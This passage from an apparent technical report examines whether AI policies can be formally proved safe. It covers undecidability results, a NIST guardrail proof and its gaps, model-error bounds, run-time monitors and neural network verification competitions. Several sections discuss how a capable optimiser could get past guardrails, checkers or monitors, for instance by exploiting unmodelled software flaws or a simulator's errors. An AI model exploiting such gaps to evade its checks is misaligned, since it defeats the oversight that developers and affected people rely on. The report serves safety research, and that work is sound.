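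A time limit of *T* steps removes the undecidability, because the gatekeeper can run the program for *T* steps and watch what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that any gatekeeper that is always correct must take essentially all *T* steps on some program, so in the worst case reading the code is no faster than running it. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, this obstruction was specific to adversarial programs and did not affect typical ones.

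Rice's theorem applies to an agent that may write arbitrary code and run it without a time limit. It does not apply to checking a policy network of fixed size against a finite world model, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic per decision and the model has finitely many states. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that nobody can verify the alignment of a fully general AI. The two theorems rule out only a verification method that works for every possible system. They leave open whether a particular system can be proved aligned, just as programmers can prove that a particular sorting program halts even though no algorithm can decide whether every program halts.

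Some questions are undecidable even for models much simpler than general programs. In a partially observable MDP, the agent sees only clues about the state, as when a robot's sensor cannot distinguish a dark rug from a stairwell. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, with no time limit, it is undecidable whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. No algorithm can even separate all the cases where some policy almost always succeeds from those where every policy almost always fails.

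This theorem is about finding a policy, whereas the hypothesis requires checking one that developers have already trained. If the policy has finite memory, each combination of memory setting and environment state can be treated as one state in an ordinary model. A robot with three memory settings in an environment with four states gives a model with twelve states, which value iteration handles easily. A recurrent network that remembers a hundred 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>3200</sup> memory settings. The check is still decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to enumerate.

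### Transformers

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders, which read a text and return a verdict, as a spam filter does. They ask whether an algorithm can decide if a given encoder returns a given verdict for at least one text. A verifier has to solve this problem to prove, for instance, that the encoder never accepts a badly formed message.

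| Class of encoder | Complexity of the problem |
|---|---|
| Idealised encoders with strong position codes and attention scores | Undecidable |
| The same, with precision limited to the logarithm of the text length | Undecidable |
| The same, with a limit on the text length | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the limit is written |
| Fixed-width numbers and periodic position codes | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
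| Fixed-width numbers and arbitrary position codes | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. How the length limit is written matters because running time is measured against the size of the problem statement. Writing a limit of a million in tally marks makes the problem statement as long as the text, while writing it in seven digits leaves the statement far shorter than the text.

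Real models use fixed-width numbers and have a limited context window, so the undecidability results don't apply to them. Checking every input is still impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million allow 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible inputs of full length. Sälzer and his co-authors expect their lower bounds to carry over to encoder-decoder transformers, which include encoders as a special case. In the idealised setting, almost all such verification problems are undecidable for encoder-decoder transformers.

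The results rule out only methods that are automatic, sound and complete all at once. A complete method proves every property that is true. Sälzer and colleagues point out that earlier methods for verifying transformers were incomplete, so the bounds do not directly apply to them.

### The NIST proof about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) models guardrails as a checker that accepts or rejects proofs. Its theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement of which the checker accepts no proof. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, the US government's standards institute, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. In June, NIST announced it as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails makes an AI system robust against all adversarial prompts. That would be bad news for anyone hoping to prove that an AI system resists manipulation,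 but it is not what the theorem states.

The unprovable statement is "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem:

- Only finitely many algorithms have *n* bits or fewer, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of some prompt.
- Suppose that the checker accepted a proof of it for some prompt. A short program could then go through all prompts and all candidate proofs, stop at the first proof that the checker accepts, and output the prompt.
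- That program has a fixed part plus about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to store the number *n*. For large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no such short program can output.

So the checker never accepts such a proof. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from this. The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the system blocks it. The paper defines forbidden prompts as those that the policy classes as unacceptable and blocks, so the guardrails already stop the prompt in the proof. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to the conclusion, because nothing gets past it even though the theorem holds for it.

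Vassilev's version for real systems with limited context windows has a gap. The fixed part of the short program includes the checker, so the contradiction appears only when *n* exceeds the checker's own length. A window of a million tokens holds about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits, and no prompt that fits in it needs a program much longer than that. The contradiction therefore cannot arise when the checker is a guardrail model larger than about 4 megabytes.

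The proof rules out a checker that can establish every truth about how compressible prompts are. It still allows a proved bound on a particular policy in a particular world model, and a guardrail that works. NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and planning for quick recovery. This advice is sensible because of the long record of successful attacks on language models, some of which Vassilev cites, not because of the theorem.

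### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many arguments that a problem is hard rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow states it as the claim that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup>. A stronger version, SETH, is the claim that for every ε > 0 there is some *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT, where each clause has *k* literals, in time 2<sup>(1−ε)*n*</sup>.

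Both are false. An OpenAI model found an algorithm that runs, apart from a polynomial factor, in time

2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>

for every fixed *k*. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of *n*, which contradicts ETH, and SETH falls with it. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, independently reports another such algorithm, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. Both companies formalised their proofs in Lean. Both algorithms also count the solutions, so they cover the problem behind the hardness of computing probabilities.

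Lower bounds that assumed ETH or SETH have therefore lost their support, including some that concern model checking. In 2016 Krishnendu Chatterjee, Wolfgang Dvořák and colleagues used SETH, among other assumptions, to argue that certain questions about MDPs with several alternative goals have no algorithm whose running time is close to linear in the size of the model. These questions may still be that hard, since the failure of the two hypotheses doesn't make their implications false, as Computational Complexity notes. In any case, these bounds concern whether a check takes linear or quadratic time in the number of states. That matters much less to the feasibility hypothesis than the number of states itself, which is exponential.

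NP-completeness doesn't depend on ETH, so the result of Katz and colleagues still holds, as do Littman's theorem and the undecidability results. P versus NP remains open. The new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general. Fortnow gives the examples of Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem, which it doesn't speed up because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It probably doesn't speed up verifying a large neural network either, since an exact translation needs variables for the arithmetic on every weight.

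The algorithm does not help solve 3-SAT in practice either. Even with base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97*n*. The paper's own parameters are far worse. Szeider calculates from them, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which records the reason for each dead end to avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat CDCL.

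CDCL itself is better evidence for the feasibility hypothesis than the refutation. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but engineers still routinely use it on large formulas because the formulas that arise in practice have structure it can exploit.

### Is checking infeasible even in principle?

Dalrymple replied that lumping can be sound, and pointed to interval MDP abstraction. Suppose a robot starts each pass at a random position *x* between 0 and 1, and its chance of slipping on that pass is 4% times *x*. The true average is 2%. There are infinitely many positions, so the checker divides the range into equal cells and uses the highest slip chance in each. With one cell, the bound is 4%. With two cells, it is the average of 2% and 4%, which is 3%, and with four cells it is 2.5%. With *k* cells, it is 2% + 2%/*k*. Each bound is true and takes finite time to compute, so a continuum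 of states does not in principle prevent the checker from proving a bound.

The same example also partly supports the objection. A bound of 2.1% takes 20 cells. If six variables each need 20 cells, the model has 64 million cells, and with twelve variables it has 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Dalrymple acknowledged that his answer makes checking possible but that it can still take a lot of computation. He expected certificates to combine lumping with many other kinds of argument, and to need a way of building world models out of parts, which he called the hard part. The dispute is therefore about how much computation checking takes, and there are three general ways to reduce it.

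**Developers can build policies that are easy to check.** Hardness theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, which no one would train to control a robot. Checking a policy with a good safety margin also takes less precision. If the specification allows a 3% chance of slipping, two cells are enough. But restricting the policy this way may make it less capable, and much of the benefit is lost if the policy contains a general planner or runs its own code. Developers also control only the policy, not its surroundings. If those include other software, or people with plans of their own, the world model is hard to check however the policy is trained. Developers could simplify the world model, but the bound they prove might then not hold in the real world.

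**Abstraction and composition avoid listing every joint state.** Ten subsystems with ten yes-or-no variables each have 2<sup>100</sup> joint states, but only 10,240 states if the checker takes them one at a time. This requires a contract for each subsystem, which is a guarantee about its behaviour that holds as long as the other subsystems meet their contracts. Someone has to find contracts that are true but still strong enough to be useful. If the subsystems interact closely, the contracts may need so much detail that checking them separately saves no work. The proved bound can also be loose. If each of ten subsystems fails with a probability of at most 0.1%, the proved bound for the whole system is 1%, even if all the failures come from the same power cut and the true probability is 0.1%.

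A certificate can also use a formula or a small neural network instead of a list of numbers. But if it uses a ReLU network, checking the certificate's inequality over a whole region involves the same problem that Katz and colleagues proved hard. An untrusted prover can supply a proof of the inequality too, such as a complete list of branch-and-bound cases, but in bad cases the list is exponentially long.

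**The checker may return "not proved".** The undecidability theorems exclude only methods that settle every case, so they limit such a checker much less. In Pérez-Acle's formulation, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that includes every program it must admit and excludes every program it must refuse. Programs in between may be admitted or refused. Such a gatekeeper still turns away some safe programs. Any sound rulebook of *n* bits omits a compliant program only about *n* bits long, so adding rules never covers every compliant program.

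No theorem determines how many useful policies a sound checker will reject. A checker that rejects everything is sound, so soundness alone is little evidence that the hypothesis is true. A rejected policy may well be safe, and the developer can retrain it, pay for a longer search, or take the cheaper option of deploying it without a proof.

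## Theory: how errors in the model weaken a proved bound

A policy can pass a sound check and still cause an accident, because the proof covers only the model. If the model of the cleaning robot leaves out a dog that chases it, the 4.7% limit on crashes is proved only for a house without one. How well the bound applies to a real house depends on how much the model differs from that house, and on how much an error of that size can change the result.

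### Small errors add up over time

Total variation is a common measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose a wheel either slips or doesn't. If the chance of a slip is 1% in the model and 1.5% in reality, the total variation is 0.005.

Suppose that in every state the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one. Then for any event that may happen within *H* steps, such as a crash,

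|*P*<sub>world</sub>(event) − *P*<sub>model</sub>(event)| ≤ *H*ε.

To see why, suppose the model and the world run side by side from the same state, with their random outcomes paired to match as often as possible. At each step, if they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε, so they match for all *H* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*H*</sup>. If they do, either both crash or neither does. The two crash probabilities can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*H*</sup>, which is never more than *H*ε. With an error of 1 in 10,000 per step, the possible difference grows with the number of steps as follows.

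| Steps | *H*ε | 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*H*</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percentage point | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 points | 63.2 |
| 100,000 | no limit at all | 99.995 |

Reinforcement learning researchers call results of this kind the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the sharper form and uses a two-state example to show that nobody can improve it without further assumptions. In robot terms, the robot never breaks down in the model, but in the world it breaks down permanently with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, which gives a 9.5% chance of a breakdown over 1,000 steps.

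Bounds on expected scores weaken in the same way. If a policy can earn up to one point per step, and each step counts 0.01% less than the one before, the older lemma allows an error nearly as large as the whole range of possible scores, while Lobel and Parr's version allows an error of half the range.

A robot that makes one decision per second takes 1,000 steps in 17 minutes. To keep the gap below one percentage point over a full day, the error per step would have to stay below about 1 in 8.6 million. Even an error of 1 in 10,000 is hard to rule out by observation. To be 95% confident that an unmodelled outcome is rarer than that, engineers need about 30,000 consecutive trials without it for each kind of situation the robot may meet.

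These are worst cases, in which the error in every state pushes towards a crash. Many real errors are harmless or cancel out, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because training a policy inside a model selects for whatever does well there, including policies that exploit the model's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that sharper analysis will not shrink the gap much, and that improvements must come from how developers train the simulator.

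### Proving the bound for a whole set of models

Adding *H*ε to a bound treats every error of size ε as possible. Engineers often know more about the errors, for example that one probability is known almost exactly while another could be almost anything. They can express this knowledge with a credal set, which contains the distributions they consider possible. If the true distributions are in the set, the robust bound holds in the real world without adding *H*ε.

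The resulting bound is looser. In the robot example, the chance of a crash from Low battery lay between 0.05 and 0.10. Suppose the engineers are less sure and widen that range, but leave the ranges from Working unchanged.

| Chance of a crash from Low battery | Proved bound on a crash, starting from Working |
|---|---|
| 0.05–0.10 | 4.7% |
| 0.05–0.20 | 6.0% |
| 0.05–0.40 | 8.4% |
| 0.05–1.00 | 15.0% |

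The proof that the robot meets its 5% specification fails once the upper limit exceeds about 0.12. If the true value is 0.06, the robot's crash probability is at most 4.2%, so it meets the specification, but engineers who cautiously set the upper limit to 0.40 can't prove it.

In the last row, knowing almost nothing about what happens on a low battery raises the bound only to 15%, because the robot's battery rarely runs low. Gaps in the model weaken the bound only a little when they concern situations the policy seldom reaches, so developers can train a policy to stay where the model is accurate.

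Widening a range helps only with outcomes that are already in the model. No range for the four listed states covers the dog.

### Soares's account of the hope

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, summarised the credal-set idea beneath Dalrymple's 2022 draft. He used a thought experiment in which an AI must put strawberries on a plate and do nothing else of consequence. People write a world model by hand, with several levels of description, and the credal set holds the many ways of filling in what they don't know. The hope is that this set is wide enough to expose every harmful plan at a level of description people can read, but narrow enough for sensible policies to pass.

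Suppose a robot can drive around a rug, with a crash probability between 1% and 3%, or straight across it, which nobody has tried. The engineers' best guess for the crash probability when crossing is 0.5%, but their range runs from 0 to 60%. A search that uses best guesses will choose to cross the rug. If the specification allows a crash probability of at most 5%, crossing fails under the credal set because its crash probability could be as high as 60%, while driving around passes because its crash probability is at most 3%.

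This works because the engineers had already listed a crash as a possible outcome on the rug. The toy example that Soares asked for is harder to build, because any policy that satisfies its theorem would have to pursue its goal in some new and milder way. Dalrymple said the example was on his list. Two years later, one of the two people who had explained the plan in 2023 said the main reason not to recommend such approaches to policymakers was the lack of any prototype.

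### Are accurate enough models available?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody has, or is close to having, a model good enough to support a strong guarantee against the dangers people worry about most.

He starts with systems that engineers have already verified. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that an onboard computer design was free of certain bugs. The proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software faults account for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%. Self-driving cars have attracted huge investment and lives depend on them, yet their world models remain rough approximations, and no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

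Biology is harder still to model. One proposal in this field is to prove that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs a starting state, and Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

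He accepts that AI will help with proving theorems, but expects much less help with modelling and specification, where he thinks the hard problems are. A theorem prover cannot supply the value of ε, because that is a fact about the world.

Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. Omohundro replied at length beneath the post, and three of his points concern the accuracy of models.

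- Engineers already build bridges that stand for a century, using equations and material tables whose range of validity they know. A proof assistant could confirm that an AI's bridge design follows the same rules.
- A proof need not simulate anything. Conservation of energy limits how far an ideal spring can swing at any time in the future, without anyone calculating its path.
- Developers can choose a specification that needs less science. A DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that lacks a signature from a safety board. The proof would then be about the machine, and the biology would stay with the board.

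The last point is the best of the three. It largely answers the example of the 36 trillion cells if a whitelist is enough, but it does not help if the AI's job is to design new drugs. Another commenter objected to the bridge example on the grounds that design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and look for cases the rules had missed. A powerful optimiser may do the same even if it does not want the bridge to collapse.

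One of Dickson's critics noted that the approach requires only a limit on the chance of failure, which need not be zero. Dickson answered that a DNA machine that makes a pathogen 1% of the time is of little interest, and that proving even a weak bound would take nearly as much detail as proving a strong one. The 15% bound in the robot table is evidence against his second claim, because proving it required almost no knowledge of one state. His first claim is harder to answer, because where a single failure would be a catastrophe, both the bound and the error in the model have to be tiny.

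### Accuracy without exactness

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) replies that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that only puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature stays below 50. The aim is a "sound overapproximation", meaning a model that allows everything the world can do and perhaps much more.

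Her answer on viruses follows this pattern. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus is harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. It is still a far smaller problem than simulating a body for years. However, the modeller would need a proven limit on the error for every pair of proteins. Dickson had also mentioned other routes to harm, such as inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

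She also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest thing to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. She notes that the approximation has no certified error bound. The robot is evidence that crude models can produce useful policies, which few people doubt.

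Ammann limits the claim to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. In a comment beneath her reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher, expressed frustration that advocates pick closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but point to general AI when they argue that it is important. He called the work "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair to an agenda less than a year old, with several funded projects still under way.

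### Must the model contain every software flaw?

A reader of the 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan posed the modest task of building a screen that reliably shows which program is running on a computer. An AI could defeat the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The reader asked whether the world model has to contain every such flaw, or whether it can be simple and include a possible zero-day whenever the AI does something unusual. If it has to contain every flaw, someone must first verify all the software and hardware involved, which would be expensive.

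The reply favoured the simple model. During training, the checker would reject and penalise any action it could not clear with high confidence using the model, which should push the AI towards simple, easily verified actions. The reader agreed that this improves the problem, because it requires proof only that a particular action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw in the computer, not that the computer has no flaws. But the reader doubted that a competitive method for proving this would be found soon, because the checker would also have to approve enough useful actions.

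A commenter on Dickson's post described why this is difficult. A program might send a distant database server a series of requests that are each ordinary but together trigger an unknown bug. The rate of such failures in past traffic, perhaps one in a billion requests, is not an upper limit for requests that a capable optimiser has chosen, because it describes only the requests people happened to send.

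Rejecting whatever cannot be verified against the model is therefore sound only if the model includes every possible behavior of unverified software. This may be acceptable for an AI that controls a warehouse through a few verified interfaces, but an AI that works across the open internet would get almost nothing approved.

### Quantum chemistry

In the same discussion, someone with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry objected to the idea that the world model need "only" cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it. Researchers cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor, and simulating the motion of the atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across takes days on hundreds of processor cores. A very capable AI might also design a device that depends on a weak force between molecules that the standard approximations ignore, and the proof would then leave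 out the force that makes the device work.

The commenter did not think this ruled out the whole plan. The AI could provide recipes and predict their effects, and people could test them in a sealed laboratory. This is reasonable, but it relies on experiments instead of the proof described in the hypothesis. Another commenter expected a specialised system to solve the problem, as AlphaFold did for protein shapes. Such a system might predict very well and still provide no limit on its error, which a credal set requires.

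In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the DNA proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, plus quantum chemistry, and calls them "wildly past the state of the art".

The objection is strongest for an AI that invents new molecules or materials. A power grid controller needs measured properties of cables and transformers, which engineers have without solving quantum equations.

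### Monitoring whether the model still fits

A proof holds only while the model is accurate, so engineers can use a run-time monitor to check the model against what the system observes. If the observations are too unlikely under every distribution in the credal set, the monitor switches the system to a simpler, more cautious policy.

In the robot's model, the probability that a stint of work ends with a low battery is at most 0.12. If the battery runs low in 25 of 100 stints, the chance of seeing 25 or more under the model is at most about 1 in 4,000. The battery may be ageing, and the monitor can send the robot to its dock before anything crashes.

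Rare errors are much harder to detect. If an unmodelled fault occurs with probability 1 in 10,000 per step, it will not occur at all in about 90% of runs of 1,000 steps, so the monitor will have nothing to detect. In the other runs, the monitor may not detect the fault until it has caused an accident.

Ammann describes a design that relies less on the model, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system, with a basic one as backup. The checker looks at least two steps ahead and tests only whether the basic controller could still bring the system back to safety. If not, the basic controller takes over at once. The benefit comes from starting each check with a fresh observation. Shorter proofs alone would not reduce the total risk, since 500 two-step checks contain as many steps as one check of 1,000. With fresh observations, the only errors that still count towards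 ε are those that put the robot beyond recovery within a couple of steps.

A proved guarantee is conditional, and run-time monitoring checks whether the condition holds. Hatfield-Dodds likes such monitoring but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. He has a point that the word "guaranteed" suggests more than a conditional proof can deliver. The basic controller also needs a proof, in a model that still holds after the main one has failed. That controller can simply stop a vacuum cleaner, but it can't stop an aircraft in flight.

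## Verification competitions: how large a neural network can be checked

A policy is usually a neural network, so a checker that follows it through an environment has to bound the network's possible outputs at every step. Neural network verification tools handle one such step in isolation. Given a range of inputs, they try to prove that the outputs stay within limits. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple cited it as evidence that people can prove statements about all the inputs in a range. Kolly and Segerie's figures, a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, also concern this kind of verification.

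### Two tiny networks

One example is a network with a single input *x*, between −1 and 1, and the output *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The task is to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5.

Interval arithmetic computes the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. Each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows for both neurons outputting 1 at once, although one of them always outputs 0. Splitting the range at *x* = 0 solves the problem, because *y* = *x* in the right half and *y* = −*x* in the left, and interval arithmetic gives *y* ≤ 1 in each.

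Linear bound propagation proves the property without a split. It bounds each neuron by a straight line instead of a number, so it tracks how the neurons depend on the same input. On this range, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the tool adds the two lines, *x* cancels, leaving *y* ≤ 1.

Bounding lines can also be too loose. The network *t* = ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is tent-shaped and peaks at 0.5 when *x* = 0.5. Suppose we want to prove *t* ≤ 0.6. The first neuron is again at most (*x* + 1)/2. The second is subtracted, so the tool needs a line below it, and any line α(*x* − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 works. Setting α = 0 gives *t* ≤ 1. The best choice, α = 1/4, gives *t* ≤ 0.75, which is still too high to prove *t* ≤ 0.6.

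The tool therefore splits on the first neuron. When *x* is negative, both neurons are off and *t* = 0. When *x* is positive, the first neuron outputs exactly *x*, and α = 1/2 gives *t* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases *t* is below 0.6, so the property holds.

### The same method on a large network

The CROWN algorithm applies linear bounds to networks with many layers. Zhang (2021), in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, shows it working backwards from the output. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team that Huan Zhang leads at the University of Illinois, combines it with branch and bound:

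1. The tool writes the output it wants to limit as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of its weight, then writes the result in terms of the layer before, and so on back to the inputs.
2. What remains is a linear function of the inputs. Its maximum is easy to find, because each input goes to one end of its range.
3. The tool adjusts the slopes α of all the lower lines to tighten the bound, using the same kind of gradient method that trains networks.
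4. If the bound is still too loose, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off.
5. It bounds each case and splits again where necessary, with a graphics processor (GPU) working on many cases at once, until it has proved every case or runs out of time.

The β lets the tool use the splits when it computes bounds. Suppose the tool has shown that an output is at most 0.5 − 0.4*z*, where *z* is the input of some neuron deep in the network and lies between −1 and 1. This allows an output as high as 0.9. When the neuron is on, *z* is at least 0, so adding β*z* with a positive β cannot make an upper bound false. With β = 0.4, the *z* terms cancel and the bound drops to 0.5. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this trick because tools had previously needed slow linear programming to take the splits into account.

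Many neurons never need a split. If a neuron's input stays positive or stays negative over the whole range of network inputs being checked, the neuron is always on or always off, and the tool can treat it exactly. Researchers call such a neuron stable. Only unstable neurons add cases, so the difficulty depends much more on their number than on the size of the network. A narrower range of inputs leaves fewer neurons unstable.

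### From a hundred neurons to a million

The figure for 2017 fits Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in the paper that proved the problem is NP-complete. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming and splits a neuron only when it has to. The team tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 neurons, so "a hundred" is slightly too low. *Verification Taxonomy*, a guide to the field, puts the limit for methods of this type at a few hundred to about a thousand neurons.

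An ACAS Xu network takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One of the properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is at least 56,000 feet away and much slower. The property covers every possible direction and heading of the other aircraft, and applies to about 1/5,000 of the network's input space.

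The figure for 2022 is roughly right for the image classifiers in that year's competition. Those still in use have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, while the ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000. Measured in parameters, the growth is a few hundredfold, far less than the ten-thousandfold increase from a hundred to a million. The 2022 competition also introduced a network that far exceeds the figure: VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLU neurons.

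The property being checked changed as the networks grew. For image classifiers, the standard property is local robustness, which means that the network gives one particular picture the same label even if every pixel changes by at most a tiny amount. A typical query takes a picture with 3,072 colour values and lets each value change by up to one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The variations this allows make up about one part in 10<sup>6468</sup> of all possible pictures of that size. That fraction exaggerates how narrow the proof is, because most possible pictures are meaningless noise, but the proof still covers only near-copies of a single picture.

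The ACAS Xu networks give a fairer measure of progress, because they and their properties have stayed the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per check, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many. The improvement is large, though some of it comes from faster hardware.

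### The 2026 competition

A competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The time limits for a set of problems usually add up to at most six hours, which allows 20 seconds per problem for a small text classifier and an average of 20 minutes for VGG16.

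The competition has grown. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), reports 8 teams and 12 sets of problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 16 sets. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems. The sets change each year, so a rise in the share of solved problems would not by itself show progress. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding a set designed to track progress.

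α,β-CROWN won. It had already won four years in a row by 2024, as Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports. The table gives its results on eight of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | advice over ranges of distance, speed and direction | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | same label when one or more pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
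| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | same label when all pixels change slightly | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | same | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | same label for all points in a box around rephrased sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
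| Control certificates | 1,000–4,000 | safety condition in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Overall, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems in the main track, but some of these were relatively easy. Nearly a third of the problems come from the text classifiers, which have only 128 hidden neurons, and without them the rate is 91%. More than a third of the settled problems were counterexamples, which are usually easier to find than proofs. Nobody proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers, whose weights and internal signals take only the values +1 and −1. The people who submit the problems also choose how hard they are. For instance, the CIFAR-100 set excludes pictures that plain CROWN could already verify.

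One entry, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample and computes linear bounds, but doesn't split the problem into smaller ones. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, proved 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the gap probably comes from branch and bound. That is encouraging for the feasibility hypothesis, which relies on AI to improve this kind of search. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, from Leiden University, found that no verifier consistently dominates and that the best ones complement each other by succeeding on different problems.

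AI is already good at writing verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write Vibecheck over two months. It came second with 97% of the winner's score, beating tools that research groups had developed for years, and the organisers found no wrong answers in its results.

### Training networks to be checkable

One set of problems in the competition directly tests the idea of training networks to be checkable. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with a method that rewards tight bounds as well as correct answers. He then ran α,β-CROWN on each network with 10,000 test pictures, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per picture.

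| Task and allowed change per colour value | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps of 255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps of 255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step of 255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

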